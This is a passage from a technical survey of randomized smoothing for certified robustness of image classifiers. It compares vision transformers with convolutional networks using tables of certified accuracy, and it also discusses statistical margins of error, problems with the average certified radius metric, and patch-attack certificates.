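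None of the later systems in the table clearly beats the DMAE ViT-L of 2022. The BEiT-v2 system scores up to about two points higher at σ = 0.5, but that difference is far too small to be meaningful on 100 images. The DMAE ViT-L has a higher summary score than FT-CADIS at all four radii reported for both. Jang and colleagues present FT-CADIS as better than all existing methods on ImageNet, but their comparison omits DMAE. The certifying adapters of Deng and colleagues (2024) score slightly higher than the DMAE ViT-L at small radii and lower at large ones.

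### The trade-off between accuracy and radius

More noise makes images harder to recognize, but it also increases the radius that a given share of votes certifies. For the DMAE ViT-L, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers certified accuracy by 4.1 percentage points at radius 0 and by only 1.2 at radius 0.5. It also raises the largest certifiable radius from 0.8 to 1.6, and 64.6% of images are certified at radius 1.0, compared with none at σ = 0.25.

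Doubling the noise again, to σ = 1.0, causes a larger drop in certified accuracy, of 11.9 points at radius 0, 13.4 at 0.5 and 11.6 at 1.0. At radius 1.5, close to the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify, σ = 0.5 is still 5.8 points ahead. For this model, σ = 1.0 is therefore worth using only for radii above 1.6.

Comparing the noise levels at a radius of 2σ also shows the loss in accuracy, because that radius always requires 97.7% of the votes. The DMAE ViT-L meets this requirement on 73.6% of images at σ = 0.25, 64.6% at 0.5 and 41.5% at 1.0. The first doubling of σ lowers the share by 9 points and the second by 23.

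These figures come from three networks, each fine-tuned at the noise level where it was tested. However, a network can also vote at a noise level it was not trained for. Lei and colleagues tested their deep rRCM in all nine combinations of training and test noise:

| Trained at | Tested at | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 68.2% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 66.8% | 59.4% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
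| 1.0 | 1.0 | 57.2% | 51.0% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 50.2% | 41.2% | 33.8% | 25.8% |

A network trained on heavy noise performs almost as well under moderate noise as one trained on moderate noise, but a network trained on light noise performs poorly under heavy noise. Training on a mix of noise levels also works. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one DMAE on noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 0.75. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy was 75.6% at radius 0 and 35.5% at radius 1.0, compared with 74.5% and 34.7% for the network trained only at σ = 0.5.

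### Summary tables that pick the best noise level

Papers usually summarize a method by its highest certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. For the DMAE ViT-L, these accuracies are 73.6% at radius 0.5, 64.6% at 1.0, 53.7% at 1.5, 41.5% at 2.0 and 27.5% at 3.0. They come from three classifiers, so they do not form the curve of any single one.

Whoever deploys the system must choose σ before knowing how large an attack will be. Choosing σ = 1.0 gives the summary's last two figures, but only 59.0%, 53.0% and 47.9% at the first three radii. Choosing σ = 0.5 comes close to the summary's figures up to radius 1.5 but certifies nothing at 2.0.

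Running all three classifiers and returning the label with the largest radius would not solve this, because a perturbation within that radius could make another classifier return a wrong label with an even larger radius.

A single network trained on mixed noise does not solve the problem either, because each noise level still defines a different smoothed classifier with its own predictions and radii.

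The best result at each radius can also be selected from more than three classifiers. In their CIFAR-10 summary, Lei and colleagues list 48.0% at radius 0.75 and 39.2% at radius 1.0. The 48.0% comes from a network trained at σ = 0.5 and tested at 0.25, and the 39.2% from one trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.5. When training and test noise match, the best results at these radii are 45.8% and 36.4%. Choosing the highest of nine results on the same 500 images also favors combinations of training and test noise that happened to do well on those images.

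### Where denoisers help most

At σ = 0.25, the off-the-shelf pipeline of a diffusion model and BEiT-L has the highest accuracy at radius 0, but only 1.1 points above the DMAE ViT-L. At σ = 1.0 and radius 3.0, the pipeline's accuracy is 13.1%, less than half the DMAE ViT-L's 27.5%.

At radius 0, the correct label needs only a majority of the votes. A strong classifier such as BEiT-L, which has 88.6% accuracy on clean images, can achieve that on slightly blurred images. A radius of 3σ requires 99.87% of the votes, so errors on more than 0.13% of the noisy copies rule it out. An off-the-shelf classifier has not been trained on denoised images or trained to give the same label to different noisy copies of an image.

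Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches with classifiers of equal size. Behind a diffusion denoiser they put a ViT with as many parameters as their standard rRCM, about 90 million, and 81.35% accuracy on clean images. The table shows the best accuracy at each radius over the three noise levels, with 10,000 copies per image:

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
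| Diffusion + ViT, off the shelf | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| rRCM | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 22.0% |

The denoiser has no advantage at small radii here, which suggests that much of the larger pipeline's lead comes from BEiT-L's strength. At large radii, the directly trained transformer is about five to six points ahead.

Training the classifier on denoised images reduces the weakness at large radii. At σ = 1.0, FT-CADIS is slightly ahead of the DMAE ViT-L up to radius 1.0 and only 2.1 points behind at radius 2.0. The BEiT-v2 system's certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 13% with the off-the-shelf classifier, 22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29% after training on worst-case noise. At large radii, adapting the classifier to noise therefore seems to matter more than using a denoiser.

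### CIFAR-10

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues uses a ViT-B here. Its row at σ = 1.0 comes from a rerun by Sun and colleagues with 10,000 copies per image instead of 100,000.

| σ | System | Year | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Diffusion + ViT-B | 2022 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 0 | 0 |
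| 0.25 | The same, fine-tuned | 2022 | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | DMAE ViT-B | 2022 | 90.4 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 44.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | rRCM | 2025 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 45.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Diffusion + ViT-B | 2022 | 77.0 | 65.8 | 53.4 | 41.8 | 32.1 | – |
| 0.5 | DMAE ViT-B | 2022 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | – |
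| 0.5 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 74.9 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 49.2 | 39.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | rRCM | 2025 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 44.4 | 36.4 | – |
| 1.0 | Diffusion + ViT-B, rerun | 2026 | 48.0 | – | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| 1.0 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| 1.0 | rRCM | 2025 | 50.0 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 29.6 | – |

The DMAE rows come from 1,000 images with 10,000 copies each, which lowers the figure at radius 0.75 for σ = 0.25. FT-CADIS has the highest certified accuracy from radius 0.5 onward at every noise level. The table omits the far higher CIFAR-10 figures of Fu and Wang and of Deng and colleagues because of the doubts about how they were obtained.

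Transformers have improved on the best convolutional results by less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. At radius 1.0, compared with the best convolutional results that Jang and colleagues list for each dataset, the DMAE ViT-L is about 20 points higher on ImageNet and FT-CADIS is 0.1 points higher on CIFAR-10.

At σ = 1.0, FT-CADIS correctly labels 66.2% of ImageNet images but only 49.6% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Image size is probably one reason. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a network can average away most of the noise. A CIFAR-10 image loses much of its content at this noise level, whichever network classifies it.

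The transformers' gains on ImageNet also look larger because the convolutional networks they are compared with are weaker there. CAT-RS, a training method for ResNets that treats easy and hard images differently, raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 58.8%. On ImageNet it reaches 38.0%, below the 49.0% of plain noise training. Pre-training may contribute too, since ImageNet photographs are more like the pre-training images than CIFAR-10's small pictures are.

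### How precise the figures are

Most ImageNet results come from a small sample of the 50,000 validation images. If the true certified accuracy is p and the test uses m randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m):

| Test images | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.5 points |
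| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.8 points |

When two systems score near 50% on separate samples of 1,000 images, their accuracies must differ by more than about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. The DMAE ViT-L's lead over FT-CADIS at σ = 0.5 is clear at radius 1.5 (7.9 points) and borderline at radius 1.0 (4.5 points). At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, its lead of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance.

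Testing both systems on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only images on which they disagree affect the difference. If one system alone certifies 60 of 1,000 images and the other alone certifies 40, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of about ±2. This calculation requires results for each image, but summary tables give only totals.

Wu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds and reported the average. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in training and noise sampling, but it doesn't make a test set of 1,000 images more representative.

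Reruns of the same system can differ by more than these margins suggest. Sun and colleagues retested the diffusion model with BEiT-L at σ = 1.0, again using 10,000 copies per image. They found accuracies of 56.0% at radius 0 (60.0% in the original paper), 29.4% at 1.5 (originally 35.5%) and 24.0% at 2.0 (originally 29.5%). Their percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests they tested 500 images. Even with that smaller sample, the gaps of 6.1 and 5.5 points at the two larger radii are slightly bigger than choosing different images would usually produce, so the setup may also have differed.

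### The average certified radius

Many papers reduce a certified-accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean radius over all m test images, with misclassified images and abstentions counted as zero:

ACR = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ · 1[image i is classified correctly]

The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Jang and colleagues report an ACR of 1.001 for FT-CADIS and 0.896 for the off-the-shelf diffusion pipeline.

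Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR), partly because a useless classifier can score well on it. If a classifier always gives the same label, every vote is unanimous, so its ACR grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

They compare such a classifier with a useful one on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The useful classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, so its smoothed version is right every time:

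| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same label | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it misclassifies half of the images.

The other main objection is that ACR rises far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. An image with less than half of its votes correct contributes nothing, so raising its share of correct votes from 10% to 40% doesn't change the score, while a tiny gain near 100% adds a lot. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a higher ACR than plain noise training on CIFAR-10 also leave more images with almost no correct votes. They then changed plain noise training to discard hard images and focus on easy ones, and reached the highest ACR on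 CIFAR-10 at the time.

Transformers show the same pattern. In Jang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 0.5, raising the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 8 increased the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.786 to 0.823. Certified accuracy rose from 22.8% to 28.5% at radius 1.5 but fell from 75.7% to 68.6% at radius 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on the radius a user needs, so it can't be judged from ACR alone.

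The version of FT-CADIS without its mask collapsed, yet its ACR at σ = 1.0 was still 0.374, more than half the 0.633 of a working network trained with plain cross-entropy. This is an example of the constant-label problem, which is why Yan and colleagues recommend always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

Sun and colleagues propose reporting how the share of correct votes is distributed across images. At a fixed noise level, the certified-accuracy curve already contains this information for shares above one half, because each share corresponds to one radius. The full distribution also shows how many images fall just short of a majority and how many fall far short. A best-of-σ summary obscures this distribution by mixing those from several noise levels.

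### A noise level for each image

Dual smoothing, which Sun and colleagues first posted in December 2025, uses a second smoothed network, the variance estimator, to choose σ for each image. The ordinary proof assumes that the original and perturbed images receive the same noise. If a perturbation could also change σ, the two noise distributions would differ in width as well as position, and the usual radius would not be valid. The final radius is therefore the smaller of the two networks' radii.

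Both radii are estimated by sampling, so either certificate could be wrong. To keep the total chance of error to at most 0.001, the method allows 0.0005 for each. This is valid even if the two errors are related, because the chance that at least one occurs cannot exceed the sum of their chances. Using 0.0005 instead of 0.001 lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ with 10,000 copies.

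A diffusion denoiser processes each noisy image before a transformer assigns the final label, using ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and BEiT-L on ImageNet. The variance estimator also takes denoised images but is convolutional, with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The noise used to smooth the estimator is at least as strong as the highest noise level it can select, so that the estimator's certified radius does not limit the result unnecessarily.

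To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first compute the radius that each noise level gives for each training image, using only 100 noisy copies. The target weight for level i is

yᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

If the three noise levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the weights are about 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, strongly favoring the middle level. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so choosing the wrong level is penalized much less. Training also uses consistency regularization.

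On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies per image, the results were:

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, off the shelf | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5, off the shelf | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0, off the shelf | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Dual, off the shelf | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
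| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Dual smoothing covers a wide range of radii with one system. After fine-tuning, it is much more accurate than σ = 1.0 at small radii and certifies some images at radius 2.5, where the two lower noise levels certify none. It also beats the multi-scale method of Jeong and Shin at every radius above 0 in the table. But without fine-tuning, at least one fixed noise level is more accurate at every radius shown, and σ = 0.5 is more accurate up to radius 1.25.

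Training the classifier better has so far brought larger gains than choosing the noise for each image. FT-CADIS with a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies 36.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and 28.4% at 1.25, while fine-tuned dual smoothing certifies 34.2% and 17.8%. The two approaches could be combined, since the dual certificate allows a different classifier at each noise level.

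## Do vision transformers certify better than convolutional networks under equal conditions?

No published comparison holds everything except the architecture equal, and the closest ones disagree. Among networks trained on clean images and placed behind a denoiser, transformers certify more images than CNNs. After both train on denoised images, the transformers' lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks at small radii and disappears at larger ones. When both train from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 images with similar settings, CNNs certify far more images, though much of their lead seems to come from settings that suit CNNs.

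### A separate denoiser for each network

The earliest comparison is also the most favourable to transformers. Shao and colleagues took public ImageNet classifiers, trained a denoiser for each one for 25 epochs with the stability loss, and certified each pair at σ = 0.25. The table gives certified accuracy at three radii:

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
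| DeiT-S | Transformer | 22 million | 77.7% | 63.5% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 49 million | 77.6% | 59.4% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 50 million | 82.7% | 51.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Modified transformer | 22 million | 80.1% | 40.4% | 30.4% | 18.2% |
| SEResNet50 | CNN | 28 million | 75.7% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 25 million | 77.6% | 45.8% | 26.8% | 12.7% |

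T2T-ViT-14 merges neighbouring patches in several steps before its transformer blocks, and SEResNet50 is a ResNet that also learns to reweight its feature channels.

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are the closest match. They have similar size and clean accuracy, and both were trained only on the ImageNet training images, yet DeiT-S has 18 points higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Extra data cannot explain this lead, since ViT-S is twice as large as DeiT-S and was pre-trained on 14 million images but scores five points lower than DeiT-S.

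DeiT's advantage might come from its training recipe, which uses much heavier image augmentation than a standard ResNet's. ConvNeXt helps test this because it is a convolutional network with a training recipe borrowed from transformers. ConvNeXt-S still trails DeiT-S by 10 points in certified accuracy, despite being larger and more accurate on clean images. This is the best evidence that transformers have an advantage beyond their training recipe.

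However, the sample behind it is small. All the certified accuracies for ConvNeXt-S and SEResNet50 are multiples of 0.4 points, while those for the other networks are multiples of 0.04, which suggests that the first two were tested on 250 images and the rest on 2,500. With 250 images, the margin of error is about six points, so DeiT-S's lead over ConvNeXt-S is real, but ViT-S's five-point lead could be chance.

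The separate denoisers are a bigger problem. The stability loss trains each denoiser through its own classifier, so identical settings can produce a good denoiser for one classifier and a poor one for another. Shao and colleagues report that training a denoiser was harder for the ResNets. With denoisers, ViT-S correctly labelled 64.8% of single noisy images, compared with 47.8% for the ResNets. Without denoisers, all the models scored 5% to 6%, so a ViT trained on clean images has no advantage on noisy images that haven't been denoised.

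Salman and colleagues had already reached 33% certified accuracy with a ResNet-50 at the same radius, using a denoiser they trained themselves. That is six points above the ResNet-50 figure in the table, which closes a third of the gap to DeiT-S. Better denoiser training might help DeiT-S too, but nobody has tried it.

The results also vary widely among transformers and with training. T2T-ViT-14 is the same size as DeiT-S and was trained on the same images, but it trails DeiT-S by 14 points at radius 0.5 and falls below ResNet-50 at radius 0.1. A ViT trained without extra data or strong augmentation reached 50.4% at radius 0.5 with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

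### One denoiser for both

Using the same denoiser for both architectures removes the largest uncertainty in comparing them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used one diffusion model to denoise CIFAR-10 images for two classifiers. The convolutional one, Wide-ResNet-28-10, is a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters per layer. It has 36 million parameters, was trained only on CIFAR-10 and labels 95.2% of clean images correctly. The transformer, ViT-B/16, has 87 million parameters, was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and labels 97.9% of clean images correctly. The certification results for both cover all 10,000 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each.

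The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius, before and after fine-tuning on denoised images:

| Radius | Wide-ResNet | ViT | ViT's lead (points) | Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | ViT, fine-tuned | ViT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70.6% | 76.7% | 6.1 | 76.7% | 79.3% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 55.7% | 63.0% | 7.3 | 63.8% | 65.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 40.0% | 45.3% | 5.3 | 49.5% | 48.7% | −0.8 |
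| 1.0 | 26.1% | 32.1% | 6.0 | 36.4% | 35.5% | −0.9 |

Fine-tuning helped the Wide-ResNet two to four times as much as it helped the ViT. The ViT's leads at radii 0.25 and 0.5 are larger than chance would usually produce. The networks are effectively tied at the two larger radii, where the Wide-ResNet's leads are small enough to be chance.

Carlini and his co-authors conclude that the off-the-shelf ViT does better because it is less affected by the differences between denoised and clean images. The fine-tuning results support this explanation, since the ViT's lead shrinks once the Wide-ResNet is also fine-tuned on denoised images. The remaining lead at radius 0 is still considerable, with 91.2% against 85.9% at σ = 0.25 and 81.5% against 74.5% at σ = 0.5. It could come from the ViT's pre-training, size or architecture.

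A much smaller CNN does even better at large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* fine-tuned a ResNet-110, which has about 1.7 million parameters, behind the same diffusion model. At radius 1.0 it reached 42.8%, compared with 35.5% for the fine-tuned ViT. Training on worst-case noise raised this to 46.6%, above the 39.9% that Jang and colleagues reached with a ViT and FT-CADIS. At radius 0.25 the fine-tuned ViT does better, reaching 79.3% compared with 69.6% for the ResNet-110 under either kind of training.

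These results come from only 500 test images, so each has a margin of error of about four points. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced a surprisingly large gain, raising the ResNet-110's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 20 points, twice the Wide-ResNet's gain. A test on all 10,000 images would show whether the lead holds.

The reported average certified radius greatly overstates the ResNet-110's advantage. At σ = 0.5, the paper gives 1.122 for the ResNet-110, while the best FT-CADIS figure for a ViT is 0.823. But the area under the ResNet-110's certified-accuracy curve, which should equal the average radius over all test images, is only about 0.84. The 1.122 figure is consistent with an average over only the correctly classified images.

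A similar experiment on ImageNet measures ordinary accuracy, not certified accuracy. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, each with and without denoised images from the same diffusion model. At test time, they added noise of several strengths to each image, denoised each version in one step and averaged the network's predictions.

On denoised images, the ResNet-50 was 4.7 points less accurate than on the original images, and the ViT was 3.3 points less accurate. After training on denoised images, the losses were 0.9 and 1.0 points. As on CIFAR-10, denoised images hurt the CNN more at first, and training on them removed the difference. The test is mild because the average includes versions of the images with little noise.

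### What happens with sharper denoised images

If the off-the-shelf ViT leads because it copes better with denoised images, the lead should shrink when those images look more like clean ones. Carlini and his co-authors ran an experiment that tests this. They replaced single-step denoising with a deterministic sampler that takes 18 steps. The classifiers kept the same weights. The table gives accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10:

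| Noise level | Single step, Wide-ResNet | Single step, ViT | Sampler, Wide-ResNet | Sampler, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 35.8% | 50.8% | 53.8% | 54.0% |

At σ = 1.0, the ViT's lead falls from 15.0 points to 0.2 because the Wide-ResNet gains 18 points and the ViT only about three. Nearly all of the ViT's lead at this noise level therefore comes from better recognizing the blurred images that a single step produces.

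The ViT is 2.7 points ahead on clean images, but on sharp denoised images its lead vanishes at the two higher noise levels. If pre-training simply made the ViT a better classifier, it should have kept a lead there. Pre-training may still explain why the ViT tolerates blur, but the two networks also differ in architecture and size, and either could be responsible. Testing a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, or a ViT trained only on CIFAR-10, would help to separate these factors.

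The experiment measures accuracy under noise, so the networks could still differ in certified accuracy. Certifying with this sampler would take 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy. Fine-tuning closed less of the gap than the sampler did, reducing the ViT's lead from 11.2 points to 7.0 at σ = 0.5 and radius 0. The pre-trained ViT may learn more from the same denoised images.

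### Training directly on noisy images

Blur from a denoiser plays no part when a network classifies noisy images directly. On ImageNet, the closest comparison of this kind is between the DMAE ViT-B of Wu and colleagues and a ResNet-50 from Jeong and Shin's 2020 work on consistency regularization:

| Noise level | Radius | DMAE ViT-B | ResNet-50 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 73.0% | 55.0% | 18.0 |
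| 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.8% | 50.0% | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 57.9% | 44.0% | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 47.8% | 34.0% | 13.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 35.4% | 24.0% | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 22.5% | 17.0% | 5.5 |

Both networks used consistency regularization, the same noise levels and no images from outside ImageNet. Much else differs:

- The ViT has 87 million parameters and the ResNet-50 has 26 million.
- The ViT had 1,100 epochs of pre-training on noisy, partly hidden images. The ResNet-50 had none.
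- The ViT's fine-tuning used strong augmentation, including blends of pairs of images, and a different learning rate for each layer.
- The ViT's certificates use 10,000 noisy copies per image and the ResNet's use 100,000, which slightly favours the ResNet.

Size alone could account for about half of the 13.9-point difference between the DMAE ViT-B and the ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0. The ViT-B has 3.3 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. The DMAE ViT-L has 3.5 times as many as the ViT-B and scores 6.7 points higher at the same setting. This estimate is rough because a CNN may gain more or less from extra parameters than a transformer does.

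Augmentation can also have a large effect. Sastry and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, at the strongest setting. A standard ResNet-50 scored 17.9% and the ViT-B/16 scored 50.8%. A ResNet-50 trained with two stronger augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, scored 39.5%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap without any change of architecture. ImageNet-C does not measure certified robustness, but these results show that comparing a ViT with a ResNet-50 that had a simpler training recipe can be misleading.

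Comparisons of ViTs with older convolutional results are common, and they reflect several years of progress in training methods as well as the change of architecture. For example, Lei and colleagues, whose models are all ViTs, compare them with convolutional results from papers published between 2019 and 2021.

### Training from scratch on CIFAR-10

CNNs do much better than vision transformers in the most direct comparison on CIFAR-10. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) trained a ResNet-110 and a ViT on noisy images at σ = 0.25, without pre-training either on other data, and certified both on the full test set.

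They used three training methods: plain noise-augmented training, consistency regularization, and SmoothMix, which blends each image with an adversarial version of itself. They also trained ViTs to copy a robust CNN:

| Training | ResNet-110, radius 0 | ResNet-110, radius 0.5 | ViT, radius 0 | ViT, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented | 81.4% | 49.7% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| SmoothMix | 76.9% | 57.4% | 69.4% | 42.3% |
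| Consistency regularization | 75.9% | 58.0% | 60.5% | 42.9% |
| Copying a ResNet-110 | – | – | 73.0% | 53.7% |
| Copying through a chain of CNNs | – | – | 74.4% | 55.9% |

With the same training method, the ResNet-110 leads the ViT by 15 to 31 points in certified accuracy at radius 0.5. But the training settings came from work on CNNs, and SmoothMix training of the ViT converged only when the learning rate was reduced to a tenth of that used for the CNNs.

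Other results confirm that the training recipe matters a great deal. Yan and colleagues trained a ViT-Tiny for twice as long and with strong augmentation, and it reached 81.6% at almost the same noise level. This is level with the ResNet-110 and 33 points above the ViT with plain noise training in the table. At radius 0.05, the ViT-Tiny's certified accuracy was 75.8%. Linear interpolation between the ResNet-110's results at radii 0 and 0.25 gives about 79% at that radius, so the ResNet may still have a small advantage beyond radius 0.

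The copying experiments point the same way. A robust network, the teacher, and a new network, the student, receive the same noisy images. Training minimizes the average distance between their lists of class scores:

L = (1/n) Σ ‖z_teacher(xᵢ + ηᵢ) − z_student(xᵢ + ηᵢ)‖₂

Here xᵢ is an image, ηᵢ is its noise, z is a network's list of scores and n is the number of images in the batch. The student's average score for the correct label equals the teacher's average score minus the average difference between the two. If that difference is small, the student's votes should be similar to the teacher's, and so should its certified radii.

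Training the ViT to copy a ResNet-110 that had been trained with consistency regularization raised the ViT's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.9% to 53.7%. Adding three intermediate CNNs, each trained to copy the previous network, raised it to 55.9%, two points below the ResNet-110. A ViT can therefore become almost as certifiably robust as a CNN using the same 50,000 images, and most of its deficit under consistency regularization came from the training.

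Copying a teacher does not always help. With a SmoothMix teacher at σ = 0.25, the ViT scored 42.3% at radius 0.5, the same as with direct SmoothMix training. At σ = 0.5, copying raised the ViT's score from 37.2% to 46.1%, compared with 50.0% for the ResNet-110. The reason for the difference is unclear, and Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their study of transformers as brief.

Certified accuracy also varies among CNNs. With SmoothMix at σ = 0.25, four convolutional designs ranged from 53.8% to 57.7% at radius 0.5. After three of them learned from the fourth, those three were within about one point of each other. An apparent effect of architecture can therefore come partly from how well the training method suits the design. A gap of three or four points between one ViT and one CNN would be no larger than the gaps between CNNs.

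### Certificates against patch attacks

One well-controlled comparison favours transformers, but it uses a different kind of smoothing. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that can change a small square of the image arbitrarily. Their defence hides everything except a narrow vertical strip, has the network classify the image, repeats this for every position of the strip, and returns the most common label.

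An attack on a square m pixels wide can affect at most Δ = m + b − 1 of the votes, where b is the width of the strip. Each affected vote can switch from the winning class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change if the winning class leads by more than 2Δ votes. On a 224×224 image with strips 19 pixels wide, a 32×32 square can affect 50 of the 224 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100.

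With the same strips for both networks, a ViT-S certified 31.6% of ImageNet images against such a square and a ResNet-50 certified 18.3%. The ResNets were also trained more carefully than in earlier work. The previous method, which also used a ResNet, had certified only 14.0%, so comparing the ViT with that result instead would have made its lead look about four points larger.

None of this shows how the networks respond to Gaussian noise. In the patch defence, the visible strip is clean and everything else is blank. The strip touches only 28 or 42 of the ViT's 196 patches. The ViT can leave out the others and connect the visible ones directly through self-attention, while a CNN has to process the blank area as well. Gaussian noise affects every patch equally, so the ViT has no clean patches to concentrate on and no blank ones to leave out.

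The guarantees do not carry over between the patch defence and Gaussian smoothing either. Completely changing a 32×32 square can move the image a Euclidean distance of 55, far beyond any radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies at the usual noise levels. Conversely, a tiny perturbation spread over the whole image affects every strip, so the patch defence gives no guarantee against it.

### What a fair test would need

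A fair test could compare DeiT-S, ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt of similar size, all trained on the same images. Any pre-training would have to be the same for each model, with a pre-training task that suits both architectures. Removing noise from complete images would suit both. Hiding patches, as DMAE does, may favour the ViT, which can skip the hidden patches.

Choosing the training recipe is harder. Shao and colleagues used networks whose designers had tuned them separately, arguing that a single recipe could favour some models. But with separate recipes, we can't tell whether a difference comes from the recipe or the architecture. It would be better to train every network with several recipes, including one designed for CNNs and one for transformers, and to spend the same effort on tuning each combination. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of any difference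 is due to chance.

Each network should then go through three tests at every noise level:

1. Train it on clean images and certify it behind one diffusion model that nobody has tuned to any of the classifiers.
2. Fine-tune it on that model's denoised images, with the same loss and number of steps for every network, and certify it again.
3. Train it directly on noisy images and certify it without a denoiser.

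All certificates should use the same test images and the same number of noisy copies per image. Publishing the vote counts for each image would let others compare the networks image by image. If two networks' certification results differ on 10% of the images, a sample of 4,000 images gives the difference in their certified accuracy to within about one percentage point.

If transformers lead only in the first test, their advantage would come from better tolerance of denoised images. If they still lead in the third test with every training recipe, the architecture probably makes the votes more robust to noise. If the leading architecture changes with the training recipe, training matters more than the choice between attention and convolution.

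## Why do the two architectures respond differently to Gaussian noise?

Vision transformers trained on clean images depend less than convolutional networks on fine detail, where most of the energy of Gaussian noise lies. The evidence for this difference is fairly good, but its cause is less clear because self-attention, the first layers and the training recipe all seem to contribute. There is little evidence that the difference lasts once both kinds of network are trained on noisy images.

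### Fine detail and coarse shape

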